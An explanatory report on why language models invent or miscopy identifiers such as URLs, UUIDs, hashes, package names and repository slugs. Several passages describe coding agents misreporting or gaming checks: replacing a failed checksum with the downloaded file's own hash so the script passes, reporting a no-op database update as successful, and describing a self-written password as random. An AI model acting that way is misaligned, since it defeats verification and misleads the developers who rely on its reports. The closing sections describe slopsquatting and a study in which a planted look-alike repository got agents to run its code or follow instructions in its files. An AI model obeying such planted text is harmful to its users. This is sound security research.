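Kalai and Vempala observe that a model is unlikely to interrupt a sentence with "actually never mind, I have no idea" because its training data lacks such retractions. Code is stricter than prose because, once a model has written `image_id = "`, the language's grammar requires some text and a closing quotation mark. If a program expects a response with a `url` field, the model has to put something there.

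The model could instead write a placeholder, or a comment saying that the developer must supply the value. Programmers do both, so the training data includes examples. But people usually fill in the real values before they publish working code, so most of the published code a model learns from already contains them.

*Refusing the Impossible*, the study in which models treated nonexistent npm packages as real 94% of the time, also tested requests for algorithms that cannot exist and requests with contradictory requirements. Across 17 open models, 54% of the responses to its 270 impossible requests contained invented material, and only 31% were refusals. Most of the rest handled the problem without refusing, for example by correcting a misspelled name. The models also received 91 similar requests that were possible, and only one of their 1,547 responses was a wrongful refusal. They could therefore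 have refused far more often without much risk of excessive caution.

In 19% of the responses that contained inventions, the model expressed doubt but wrote the code anyway. Another 66% gave no warning at all. Only 4% of the inventions by CodeLlama 7B and CodeGemma 7B, from 2023 and 2024, came with a warning, compared with 29% for the three models that invented least, all from 2026. The researchers suggest that models learn to detect a problem before they learn to act on it.

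The newer models also invented something in only 23 to 29% of their responses, compared with 84 to 90% for the older two. Code with a warning therefore rose only from about 3.5% to 7.6% of all 270 requests. The trend across all 17 models was weak, and a person who checked a sample of the labels for this behaviour agreed with the automated judge only 67% of the time. The evidence suggests that the best recent open models more often warn the user before inventing something, but most of their inventions still come without a warning.

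The effect of size fits Kalai and Vempala's distinction between arbitrary facts and facts that follow rules. Models with at most 7 billion parameters invented something in 84% of their responses to theoretically impossible requests, compared with 32% for models with at least 80 billion. For plausible packages and features that did not exist, the rate fell only from 88% to 61%. A model can learn from textbooks that no algorithm can solve a certain problem, but it cannot infer from a rule that nobody has published a package called `dotenv-vault-lite`. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, supplied an installation command, configuration options and a security tip for that package. The study did not include requests for specific UUIDs or hashes, but those are even more arbitrary than package names.

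The wording of a request mattered too. Models invented something in 64% of cases when users asked for an example for internal documentation, and in 43 or 44% when the request came from a learner or was a quick, casual question. The researchers warn that tools that turn work tickets into prompts may be riskier than a chat window because they present every task as routine.

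## How does splitting text into tokens affect URLs, UUIDs and hashes?

Missing knowledge is the main reason models invent identifiers, but a model can also reproduce a string incorrectly even when it is in the prompt or the model's weights. The risk depends partly on how many tokens the string takes. A URL consists mostly of familiar pieces, while a UUID or hash breaks into many short fragments.

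### How byte-pair encoding works

A program called a tokeniser splits text into tokens before the model processes it. The simplest kind uses one token per character. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), a written guide, begins with such a tokeniser for a file of Shakespeare. This tokeniser has only 65 different tokens, but it uses eight tokens to encode "hi there".

GPT-style models use byte-pair encoding instead, which gives common stretches of text their own tokens. Before the model is trained, a program builds the list of tokens. It starts with single bytes (roughly, single characters) and finds which two tokens most often appear side by side in a large sample of text. It adds that pair to the list as a new token, joins the pair wherever it occurs, and counts again. In English, `t` and `h` would join early, and `th` and `e` could then join into `the`. After tens of thousands of rounds,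 the list contains whole words and many common pieces of code.

The tokeniser then uses the finished list to split any new text. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) gives the example "tiktoken is great!", which becomes `t`, `ik`, `token`, ` is`, ` great` and `!`. The everyday words take one token each, but the unusual name "tiktoken" takes three.

Web addresses are common in training text, so their standard parts have become tokens. Lundberg and Ribeiro, in *The Art of Prompt Design*, show how the tokeniser of StableLM, a small open model, cuts up the address of a Google search:

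`http` `://` `www` `.` `google` `.` `com` `/` `search` `?` `q`

These 11 tokens cover 30 characters, and nearly every one is a word or punctuation mark that has a function in the address. The opening `https://github.com/` takes few tokens for the same reason.

Random hexadecimal digits contain no long stretches that recur often enough to join. The documentation by japlete, in *utf-token*, a tool that shortens identifiers for language models, shows what happens to 32 hexadecimal digits, the length of a UUID without its hyphens. The tokeniser is o200k, which the tool uses for GPT-5 and later OpenAI models. It cuts the first 24 digits into 12 tokens:

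`215` `a` `ada` `34` `d` `098` `7` `eb` `fb` `9` `de` `132`

The other eight digits take five more, so the whole string needs 17 tokens. The splits follow no regular pattern, and `d` is sometimes a token by itself and sometimes part of `ada` or `de`. Hyphens add more tokens. Hale found in *Using UUIDs in prompts is bad* that a UUID took 24 tokens in OpenAI's online tokeniser, while a three-digit number took one.

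Other models may split the same string differently. Willison (2026) quotes an experiment in which seven OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to the GPT-6 family, gave identical token counts for 31 test files. The split above therefore probably applies to GPT-6 too, though OpenAI hadn't confirmed that the models use the same tokeniser.

The 2021 Codex used GPT-3's tokeniser, which suited prose better than code. It wasted the most tokens on indentation, so Chen and colleagues added tokens for runs of spaces of different lengths, which reduced the number of tokens needed for code by about 30%. The change didn't reduce the number needed for hexadecimal strings, which contain no spaces.

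### Writing an identifier one token at a time

The model writes tokens in order, and in ordinary generation it can't go back and change one. In a URL, the earlier tokens narrow down the next one. After `www`, `.`, `google` and `.`, for example, `com` is a very good guess. But the first half of a random UUID doesn't help the model predict the second half.

A model copying a string from the prompt can still follow the source, but nothing in the string itself helps it catch a mistake. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, point out that when one digit of a long decimal is wrong, nearby digits do not "pull" the model back towards the right answer. Grammar and meaning do this all the time in prose.

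One wrong token spoils a copied identifier, just as one wrong digit spoils a recalled hash, so the risk grows with the number of tokens. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets a string of n tokens right with probability pⁿ. The accuracies in this table are illustrative, not measured:

| Accuracy per token | Three-digit number (1 token) | UUID (25 tokens) | 100 UUIDs (2,500 tokens) |
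|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 77.8% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 97.5% | 8.2% |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.75% | 77.9% |

At 99.9% per token, one UUID is fairly safe, but a list of 100 will almost certainly contain a mistake.

Token boundaries cause a different problem when a prompt stops partway through a URL. Lundberg and Ribeiro gave StableLM a prompt ending in `http:`, and the model added a space before `//www.google.com`, which made the URL invalid. The tokeniser normally turns `://` into one token, so in training the model had hardly ever seen a lone `:` token followed by `//`. When the prompt ended in `http` instead, the model wrote a properly formed URL.

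This matters most for autocomplete tools, which have to continue from wherever the programmer stopped typing. A fix called token healing removes the last token of the prompt and makes the model begin its output with that token's characters. With token healing, StableLM completed `http:` with a well-formed address on man7now.com. Token healing puts the slashes in the right place but doesn't check whether the page exists.

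### How accurately models copy

The best recent models copy random text far more accurately than the 99.9% row suggests. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 random lower-case letters, 50 at each length, and the models were near-perfect. A SHA-256 hash has only 64 characters, so copying one from a prompt should be easy for them.

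The same models often failed on long runs of a repeated letter. When Guo and colleagues asked Qwen3.5 to copy 300 b's, it once produced 79,984 characters. They explain both results by how models usually copy. A model finds the place in the source that matches what it has just written, then writes whatever comes next there. A few characters are usually enough to identify one place in random text, but not in a row of b's, where every place looks the same.

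*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models had to copy strings made up of only two symbols, or turn a list of measurements into a Python list, and their accuracy often fell well below 50% on longer inputs. But the researchers chose inputs with repeated passages, such as readings from a regular wave, so these failures are weak evidence about hashes.

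The explanation suggests how a model could miscopy identifiers, though neither study tested this. In a list of 100 random 32-digit strings, about 60 pairs of four-digit stretches will match by chance. A model that relied on only the last four digits could therefore start copying one string and continue with another. If it relied on the last eight, this would almost never happen. Long URLs from one site are riskier because they can share dozens of characters and differ only near the end. A model that confuses two of them may write an address that works but leads to the wrong page.

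In a test closer to a programmer's task, Haque and colleagues gave 11 open models lists of 28-digit decimals and asked for Python code containing every number exactly. When the list had 100 numbers, about 41% of runs copied them all correctly. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, made no errors in any of its roughly 200 runs, which covered about 20,000 numbers. At 99.9% accuracy per token and about ten tokens per number, it would have got around 200 of them wrong.

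None of the 4,400 runs with 300 or 500 numbers was perfect. Wrong digits can't be the whole explanation, since gpt-oss-120b had made no errors on the shorter lists. Its best attempt at 500 numbers contained 271 of the right ones, which could mean that it reached a limit on output length or stopped early. Haque and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had no record of output lengths. More than half of all the runs with 500 numbers contained none of the right numbers. The compounding formula is therefore unreliable for long lists, because models also lose their place, stop early or abandon the task.

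The only direct comparison between UUIDs and short numbers comes from a small test by Hale, whose company, Boundary, makes a tool for structuring models' output. Claude Haiku had to sort 200 items into 100 groups. It made 29 and 68 errors in two runs when UUIDs identified the groups, and 7 and 5 when integers did. With half as many items and groups, all versions produced only 2 to 4 errors. The counts include missing groups and wrong totals as well as misspelled UUIDs, so they don't show how often the model miscopied a UUID. They do suggest that UUIDs cause more errors when a smaller model has to handle many of them at once, which is why some developers replace them with short numbers.

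### What tokenisation doesn't explain

Suppose a tokeniser had a single token for every UUID in the company's test database. A model could no longer misspell the UUID for Harbour Books, but it could still choose the wrong one. If neither the prompt nor the training data linked Harbour Books to its UUID, the model could only pick the right token by chance.

Models also invent package names, which are usually short and made of familiar words, so awkward tokens can't be the only cause of invention. And models copy long random strings almost perfectly when the source is in their context, even though those strings split into awkward fragments. Tokenisation can therefore help to explain a UUID that differs from the real one by a digit or two, or a partly memorised hash that starts correctly and then goes wrong, but not a UUID that has nothing in common with the real one.

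### Why a program has to compute hashes

Unlike a random UUID, a hash can be computed from the file or message it belongs to, but a language model without tools is very poorly suited to the calculation.

SHA-256 divides its input into 64-byte blocks and keeps a running state of eight 32-bit numbers. It updates the state in 64 rounds per block, or about one round per byte, so a 1 MB download takes about a million rounds. Each round needs the exact result of the one before. It shifts bits around, combines some of the numbers bit by bit, and adds others together, discarding anything that doesn't fit into 32 bits.

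If a model writes the hash straight after the question, it must finish all these rounds before it chooses the first token, because even the first digit depends on the last round. But a model does only limited calculation for each token. It could write out the intermediate results first, but then it would have to get all of them right.

A small error in computing a hash can also change most of its digits. *PVMark* (2025) found that changing a single bit of the input changed about half of the output bits in SHA-256 and five other hash functions, averaged over 5 million runs. In a SHA-256 hash, that alters about 60 of the 64 hexadecimal digits, and an error in an early round of the computation has a similar effect. This makes the procedure very hard to learn from examples, because a model that gets most of the steps right predicts the digits no better than one that guesses.

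The design of language models doesn't rule out calculating a hash. In *Implementing an SHA transformer by hand*, a programmer tries to build a transformer, the type of network behind these models, that computes a hash of the same family. Exact arithmetic is also less of an obstacle than it used to be. In June 2026, *LLM Mental Math* reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 correctly answered all 35 of its multiplication questions, including products of two nine-digit numbers. A hash, however, requires thousands of exact operations in a row.

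Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested whether gpt-oss-120b could complete a long calculation of this kind. They used MD5, an older hash function that updates four 32-bit numbers over 64 rounds per block, and kept each input short enough to fit in one block. Ordinary programs did the arithmetic. The model had to call them 196 times in the right order and carry the four numbers correctly from each call to the next.

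On one hosting service, 34 runs produced a hash, and 21 of them (62%) were correct. Another 71 runs produced no hash because the model got stuck in a loop or stopped early, or because the researchers abandoned the run during development. If every call were equally likely to fail, a 62% success rate would mean about 99.75% accuracy per call. At 99% accuracy per call, only 14% of runs would succeed. The most common fresh mistake was putting the four numbers in the wrong order at the end of a round. In seven long runs, the model skipped the same eight rounds, 40 to 47.

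Success also depended on letting the model see its own earlier reasoning. Without it, runs usually collapsed within 24 calls.

In a harder version, a second copy of gpt-oss-120b did the arithmetic instead of the programs. It worked out each step three times, and the majority answer counted. Pai and Xian report that the two copies could compute the hash this way, but don't give a success rate. The second copy's typical mistake was to subtract the wrong multiple of 2³² when a sum grew too large.

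Pai and Xian's results show that a model with enough support can sometimes compute the hash of a short input. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) therefore goes too far in stating that a model cannot compute hashes for new inputs, though it may have memorised the MD5 hash of a common string such as "hello". Even Pai and Xian's best setup often failed, on a simpler function than SHA-256 and an input of at most 55 bytes. A coding agent that runs `sha256sum` on the file only has to copy 64 digits from the output.

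## Does a lower temperature stop the inventions?

Lowering a model's temperature makes its choice of each token more predictable. This helps when the model has almost memorised a string, because slips become rarer. If the model has never learned the string, a lower temperature mostly makes it invent the same one repeatedly.

### What temperature changes

The model produces a score for every token it could write next. The software around it turns the scores into probabilities, using the temperature T:

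probability of a token ∝ exp(score / T)

The formula uses ∝, which means "is proportional to", because the software then scales the results to add up to 100%. The odds between two tokens at temperature T are their odds at T = 1 raised to the power 1/T. Odds of 3 to 1 at T = 1 become 9 to 1 at T = 0.5 and about 1.7 to 1 at T = 2.

*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) explains that as the temperature T approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 100%, and as T grows without limit, all tokens become equally likely. Setting T = 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software instead takes the highest-scoring token every time, a method called greedy decoding.

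Suppose a model has half-memorised a download address that takes 20 tokens to write. At each step it chooses between the right token and one wrong token. At T = 1, the right token has a 98% chance, or odds of 49 to 1. Those odds rise to 2,401 to 1 at T = 0.5 and fall to about 13 to 1 at T = 1.5.

Suppose the model has to write a digit of a customer's UUID it has never seen, and all 16 hexadecimal digits have the same score. Dividing equal scores by the temperature leaves them equal, so lowering the temperature doesn't make any digit more likely.

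| Temperature | Right token at each step of the address | Whole address right | Right digit in the unknown UUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.96% | 99% | 1 in 16 |
| 1 | 98% | 67% | 1 in 16 |
| 1.5 | 93.1% | 24% | 1 in 16 |

At temperature zero, the software has to break the tie between the 16 digits arbitrarily, for example by taking the first in its list, and it will normally pick the same digit next time. In practice the scores are never exactly equal, so the model starts to repeat digits before T reaches zero. If one digit has an 8% chance at T = 1 and the other 15 share the rest evenly, its chance rises to 49% at T = 0.1, even though the model has no more information about the customer than before.

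Low temperature protects the half-memorised address only if the right token has the highest score at every step. If the right token has a 40% probability at just one of the 20 steps and its rival has 60%, the model writes the whole address correctly 27% of the time at T = 1, 31% at T = 0.5, less than 2% at T = 0.1, and never at T = 0.

Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before choosing, as the first Codex did with its 95% cut-off. At T = 1, that rule alone would be enough to get the original half-memorised address right, because each correct token has a probability of 98% and would be the only one kept. It would not remove any of the 16 equally likely digits, because 15 of them add up to only 93.75%, which is below the cut-off.

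### Package names at different temperatures

Studies of package names disagree about how much temperature matters, but none found that lowering it eliminates inventions. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* reported that the average invention rate for Python fell from 24.7% with ordinary sampling to 19.3% with greedy decoding, a reduction of about a fifth. The greedy rate had a margin of ±0.00, compared with ±0.67 for ordinary sampling, as you would expect if the models repeated the same inventions in every greedy run.

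Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, found that temperature had no significant effect. They asked models for code in Rust, a programming language whose packages are called crates, and varied the temperature from 0 to 2 for four of the models. Between 16.2% and 26.1% of the crate names were invented, with no consistent trend. They contrast this with Spracklen and colleagues' tests with Python and JavaScript, in which higher temperatures often led to more inventions.

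The rate may have stayed flat partly because of what was counted as an invention. Nearly half of the "invented" names were real parts of Rust's standard library that the code referred to in the wrong way, and there is no obvious reason why a lower temperature would fix that misunderstanding. Some of the most frequent names, such as `ttcplistener` and `thashset`, look like real Rust types with a stray "t" in front, so the program that extracted the names may have made mistakes. One model's rate also stayed between 20.65% and 21.10% as the temperature rose to 5. At that setting, odds of 49 to 1 shrink to about 2 to 1 and the code should become incoherent, so something else was probably still limiting the choice of tokens.

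When a model's most likely answer is wrong, a low temperature makes the model more likely to repeat it. *Studying How Configurations Impact Code Generation in LLMs* (2025) tested ChatGPT by repeating each coding request ten times at various temperatures. Temperature made little difference to the average response, but at low settings ChatGPT sometimes failed a fairly simple task every time. At higher settings it occasionally produced plausible code for methods it otherwise never managed, though it did worse on the easier ones. Retrying at a higher temperature might therefore produce the right URL or package name, if somebody checks the results, but not an unknown UUID.

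### Web addresses for 913 brands

*Phantom Squatting* (2026), by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, tested temperature on a much larger scale. Unit 42 sent 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two small models, released in April and June 2025, at temperatures of 0.1, 0.7 and 1.5. The answers contained 2.1 million unique URLs.

Unit 42 found that 34.64% of URLs pointed to non-existent domains at a temperature of 0.1, 32.52% at 0.7 and 43.10% at 1.5. Lowering the temperature from 1.5 to 0.7 cut the share by more than ten percentage points, but lowering it further to 0.1 raised the share by about two. The choice of model mattered more than temperature, with rates of 44.6% for one model and 27.5% for the other.

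Some inventions appeared at all three temperatures. For example, one model gave the same `admin.` address for a postal service's online marketplace at each one. This consistency makes it easier for criminals to predict an invented domain or repository slug and register it before anybody requests it.

Unit 42 also checked which part of each failed URL the model had invented. In `https://api.example.com/v1/events`, the domain is `example.com`, the subdomain is `api` and the path is `/v1/events`. Of the 809,455 failed URLs, Unit 42 attributed 49.7% to an invented path on a real domain, 39.5% to an invented subdomain and 10.8% to an invented domain.

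This breakdown doesn't fit the method the study describes. Unit 42 checked URLs with a domain lookup, which finds the machine behind a name such as `api.example.com`. The lookup ignores the path, so it can't detect a missing page on a working site, but about half of the URLs counted under non-existent domains have that fault. The researchers also loaded pages from sites that existed, but they don't explain whether missing pages entered the count that way.

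The study's headline figure of about 250,000 unregistered domains has a similar problem. Each URL has one domain, and by Unit 42's own breakdown, only about 87,630 URLs had an invented domain.

The rates are also a poor guide to ordinary use. Unit 42 wrote the prompts to exploit known weaknesses, such as models' tendency to accept a false premise. One prompt asked for the marketplace's "payment gateway sandbox", a test system for payments that may never have existed. The researchers ignored answers without a URL, so the rates wouldn't show whether a model answered "I don't know" more often at one temperature. Palo Alto Networks also sells protection against the threat the study describes.

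Counting unique URLs distorts the rates further. If 90 answers give a brand's real home page and ten give ten different invented addresses, only 10% of the answers are wrong, but 10 of the 11 unique URLs are. A higher temperature produces more variants of the same wrong address, so part of the increase at 1.5 may come from the way Unit 42 counted. The comparison between temperatures is still more informative than the rates, because Unit 42 used the same prompts at each setting. The comparison is a reason to avoid very high temperatures, but it gives no reason to expect fewer inventions at 0.1 than at 0.7.

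### New UUIDs and other random strings

When a developer wants a UUID for a new record, the main danger is repetition, and lowering the temperature makes it worse.

UUIDs let separate computers create unique identifiers without coordinating with one another, as the standard that defines them, the IETF's *RFC 9562*, explains. This works because proper random generators almost never repeat themselves. It would take about 2.7 × 10^18 version 4 UUIDs to reach an even chance of a single repeat. (*A Comparative Analysis of Identifier Schemes* (2025) gives 1.9 × 10^18, but its last step drops a factor of √2.)

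UUIDs from a language model can repeat much sooner. In *LLMs and UUIDs*, a discussion on a forum for the Julia programming language, a developer describes getting a duplicate-key error because the model had started to repeat its own UUIDs. A database returns this error when a new record has the same identifier as an existing one. Without that check, the database would have accepted the second record, and later lookups could have returned the wrong one.

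That is a single anecdote, and no published study appears to have measured the randomness of model-made UUIDs. The closest evidence is about passwords. For *Vibe Password Generation*, the security company Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 "Please generate a password" 50 times at T = 0.7, each time in a new conversation. The replies contained only 30 distinct passwords, and `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` appeared 18 times. Claude gave that same password in all ten attempts at T = 0, and in two of ten at T = 1, the highest setting available for Claude.

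Irregular also used the token probabilities that GPT-5.2 reported for one such password to estimate its strength at about 20 bits, or roughly a million guesses. A random 20-character password has more than 120 bits, and each bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. The 15th character had a 99.7% chance of being a 2. Even at T = 2, that chance would be about 95% if only one other character were possible, so a moderate increase in temperature can't make such a string random.

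One of Irregular's examples looks much like part of a UUID. A coding agent wrote an API key ending in `4f8a9c2e1b7d3f6a0e5c8b9d`, in which digits and letters alternate throughout. A random string of 24 hexadecimal characters would alternate this way about once in 18 million tries.

Newer models also repeat themselves when asked for random numbers. Żatuchin (2026), in *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, asked each of six models 200 times for six random numbers between 1 and 49, at the default temperature. GPT-5.6 Luna returned only eight different sets, and one set made up 101 of its answers. In 200 fair draws, the chance of any repeat is about 1 in 700. Grok 4.5 was the most varied, with 93 different sets, but its most common set rose from 8% to 72% of answers when the prompt mentioned a lottery. Żatuchin did not rule out that some providers had stored and resent earlier answers,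 which would also produce repeats.

Asking for a longer string doesn't solve the problem. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by collecting 1,000 random 16-character strings from each. All six clearly favoured some characters over others, and Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available. In a related test, Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its strings with `K7mP9xQ2`. Passwords from Claude 4.5 models often begin with `K7#mP9`, according to Irregular, so models from different companies can produce nearly the same "random" characters.

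Different projects could therefore end up with the same identifier. Copied examples add to this risk. The UUID `550e8400-e29b-41d4-a716-446655440000` appears in much public documentation, and a model that recalls it instead of making up a new one may give it to two unrelated developers. Each copy is well formed, so neither developer will notice a problem until their records are combined in one database. Predictable UUIDs are also a security risk in programs that use them in private links, because an outsider may be able to guess one.

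A coding agent can avoid all this by running a random generator, but it doesn't always do so. When Irregular asked the Codex agent, running GPT-5.3-Codex, for a password, it sometimes used a secure generator and sometimes wrote the password itself and described it as strong and random. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) warns that code can repeat values too, because programs often set a fixed seed, the starting value for a random generator, and the same seed produces the same "random" values in every run.

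### Varying answers at zero, and models without the setting

Hosted models don't always give the same answer at T = 0. Irregular notes that they typically retain some randomness, though its own ten passwords at that setting were identical, and Żatuchin treats the variation as an established finding. One likely cause is that servers process requests in batches of different sizes, which can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding, shifting the scores very slightly. The shift hardly matters for a well-memorised address, where the right token scores far above the rest, but it could easily change which of 16 hexadecimal digits ranks first when their scores are nearly equal. An invented UUID may therefore change between runs at T = 0, but it may also repeat, so a developer who asks twice and gets the same answer can't conclude that it is correct.

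Many current OpenAI models don't let developers choose a temperature. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does not support custom values. The company's guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove the setting from their requests unless reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before answering, is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so those two don't accept a custom temperature. The guide doesn't list GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol, the newest models in Codex, but they probably don't accept one either, since their direct predecessors don't.

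## What happens when a coding agent acts on an identifier it invented?

An invented identifier in a chat reply has no effect until somebody uses it, but a coding agent often uses one immediately to download a file, clone a repository or change a record. If the identifier doesn't refer to anything, the command usually stops with an error, and the agent or developer can correct the mistake. But if it happens to refer to a different file, repository or record, the command runs on that one without an error.

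### Loud and silent failures

Most kinds of identifier can fail in either way.

| Invented string | Loud failure | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Download URL | The server returns a 404 error | The address leads to a different file |
| Package name | The registry has no such package | Somebody else has registered the name |
| Repository slug | GitHub has no such repository | The slug belongs to another project |
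| Commit hash | Git finds no such commit | A shortened hash matches a different commit |
| Customer's UUID | The program reports that there is no such customer | An update changes no records and finishes without an error |

The last row can surprise people who don't work with databases, because a database normally treats an update that matches no records as a success. If an agent uses an invented UUID to change the address of Harbour Books, the database changes zero records and returns no error. The customer's old address stays in the database, and the agent may report that the update worked.

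A loud failure can also come too late to be much use. If an agent puts an invented URL into code that runs only when a payment fails, nobody will see the 404 until a payment fails.

An agent can hide a visible failure while trying to fix it. An invented checksum for the parsing library would stop the installation script, as it should. The agent might then replace the invented checksum with that of the file it had just downloaded. The script would run, but the check would no longer show that the file was the one the library's maintainers published.

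### Why numbers are risky

Invented numeric identifiers are especially likely to fail silently, because programs often assign numbers in order with few gaps. Suppose a shop has numbered its orders from 1 to 50,000 and deleted 5,000 of them. If an agent invents an order number in that range, it has about a 90% chance of matching a real order, and a refund for that order would go to the wrong customer. With version 4 UUIDs, the chance of matching any of the 45,000 remaining orders would be practically zero.

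Copying mistakes are also more dangerous with short numbers than with UUIDs, because the wrong number is much more likely to belong to something real. Swapping two digits turns order 18,204 into order 18,240, which probably exists too. Replacing UUIDs with short numbers may still reduce the number of mistakes, since Hale's small test suggests that a model handles short numbers more accurately.

Access controls block some of these mistakes, since a well-built service won't let one customer's account change another customer's order. They don't help when the agent uses an administrator's credentials, which cover every order in the shop.

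### Cloning a repository by name

The best data on what agents do with guessed identifiers concerns repository slugs. People often remember a project's name but not its owner, so they ask an agent to clone it (download a copy with its history) and leave it to work out the rest of the slug. Spira, Cohen and colleagues measured how often this goes wrong in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*.

The researchers first tested six models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families without search or other tools. They asked each model 100 times for a command to clone each of 15 repositories. Ten of the repositories dated from 2025 and had appeared on GitHub's list of trending projects. The other five dated from 2013 to 2018.

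The models got the owner wrong in 92.4% of answers for the recent repositories and 0.9% for the old ones. In 53 of the 60 combinations of a model and a recent repository, all 100 answers were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on the recent repositories, with 72.3% of its answers wrong, while the two Gemini models never named a correct owner for any of them.

Spira and colleagues attribute the gap to what was in the training data. The only repositories that a model got right were older than its official training cutoff, which supports their explanation. But each of the old repositories also had more than 180,000 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks), while most of the recent ones had fewer than 30,000. Models have probably seen the famous slugs many more times, so a little-known repository from 2016 could easily have a much higher error rate than 0.9%.

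Many of the wrong answers used the repository's name as its owner. A project called `tidy-parser`, for example, would become `tidy-parser/tidy-parser`. All six models did this, in 46 or 47% of the slugs from the GPT models, 15 to 38% from Gemini and 10 to 16% from Claude.

In another 34 to 64% of slugs, depending on the model, the owner was a real GitHub account with no connection to the project. Opus 4.5 named Anthropic, the company that makes the model, as the owner of a project called vibe-kanban in all 100 answers. The models also used placeholders such as `username`, which a developer can recognise, in up to 12% of answers.

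In 26 of the 60 combinations, a single slug made up more than half of the answers, and in 12 of those it made up at least 90%. The most varied combination produced 91 different slugs.

In 27% of the answers for recent repositories (1,602 of 6,000), the named owner did not exist on GitHub, so a stranger could have registered that username. This is a better measure of the danger than the paper's claim that anyone who registered the right username could intercept most of the requests in the repetitive combinations. That claim is too strong because the most frequent slugs listed in the paper include some that are correct and some whose owners already exist. For example, only Anthropic can create a repository called `anthropics/vibe-kanban`.

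### What happens when the agent searches first

A coding agent with a search tool can look up a repository's owner before cloning it. Spira and colleagues tested this in Cursor CLI, a command-line coding assistant, with three models and five recent repositories. The agent produced a usable slug in 1,381 of 1,500 runs.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Searched the web first | 877 (93.4%) | 62 (6.6%) |
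| Did not search | 4 (0.9%) | 438 (99.1%) |

The models chose whether to search, so this was not a controlled experiment. But the gap is so large that searching must explain most of it, especially since a model has few other ways to learn who owns a new repository. Searching would make much less difference for a famous old repository.

Searching does not help much when several projects share a name. When simply asked to clone antigravity-manager, one of the five repositories, Gemini 3 Flash searched every time and still chose the wrong slug in 55% of runs. Cloning the wrong repository is likely to raise no error, because a slug taken from search results usually belongs to a real repository.

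Whether an agent searched depended heavily on how the request was worded. The next table shows averages across the five repositories for two of the models. GPT-5.2's pattern was much like Gemini's.

| Request | Gemini 3 Flash searched | Gemini 3 Flash was wrong | Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched | Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "clone X" | 99% | 12% | 21% | 79% |
| "I need to clone X" | 95% | 13% | 53% | 49% |
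| "print a shell command to clone X" | 2% | 98% | 49% | 50% |

Gemini nearly always searched when it had to clone the repository itself, but almost never when it only had to print the command. It may have treated the second request as a writing task that needed no research, though the experiment didn't test this. A developer who pastes the printed command into a terminal still gets the wrong repository. Requests phrased as questions were the safest with all three models, but even those failed about half the time for antigravity-manager.

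Error rates also varied by model. In a separate test, six models in Cursor CLI received the same plain request to clone each of the ten recent repositories. Claude Opus 4.5 made no errors in 155 usable runs, and four models from Google and OpenAI were wrong 1.5 to 8% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong 71.5% of the time. It searched in 31% of runs, and was right in all of those and none of the others.

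Google's coding assistant, Gemini CLI, searched in only about 15% of 500 runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash. It gave no usable command in 213 runs, and 82% of the slugs in the other 287 were wrong.

Spira and colleagues conclude that the application is the critical factor, but their comparison doesn't establish this. Gemini CLI ran an older model than the Gemini models in Cursor CLI, so the difference could come from the model, the application or both. Within Cursor CLI, the error rate ranged from zero to 71.5% depending on the model.

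They did not test the Codex agent, and companies have since replaced most of the models they used. The effect of searching is the result most likely to carry over to newer agents, because no model can recall the owner of a repository that appeared after its training.

### When somebody else registers the name

An invented name that causes an error now can later be accepted without one, because anyone can register it in the meantime. Registering such a name deliberately is called squatting.

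An attacker can publish a package under a name that models tend to invent and wait for someone to install it, which Unit 42 calls slopsquatting. Installing a package, or running a program that imports it, usually runs the package's code. The attack is practical because models often repeat the same invented names, which an attacker can find by asking a model the same questions as its users.

Attackers can exploit invented repository slugs in a similar way. Spira and colleagues registered a slug that models often invented for one popular project and tested it on six coding assistants, including Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot. All six sometimes fetched the researchers' repository instead of the real one, then ran its code or followed instructions in its files. This happened in 4 to 13 of 20 trials, depending on the assistant and the test. GPT-5.2-Codex, running inside Cursor, did so in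 4 of its 20 trials.

The public copy of the repository was a harmless duplicate of the original, and the researchers added the test code only on their own machine. (This also means that they didn't test whether GitHub would have detected and removed a malicious version.)

A cloned repository poses a risk that an ordinary package does not, because the agent often reads the project's documentation to find out what to do next. The agent may treat an instruction there to run a suspicious program as part of its task, whereas a person would have to be persuaded to run it.

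The same study found a similar problem with skills, which are add-ons for personal-assistant agents. The researchers made 140 attempts to install 14 skills through an assistant called OpenClaw, and 127 attempts (90.7%) led to an unregistered name. The researchers chose skills whose names looked easy to get wrong, so the rate doesn't apply to skills in general.

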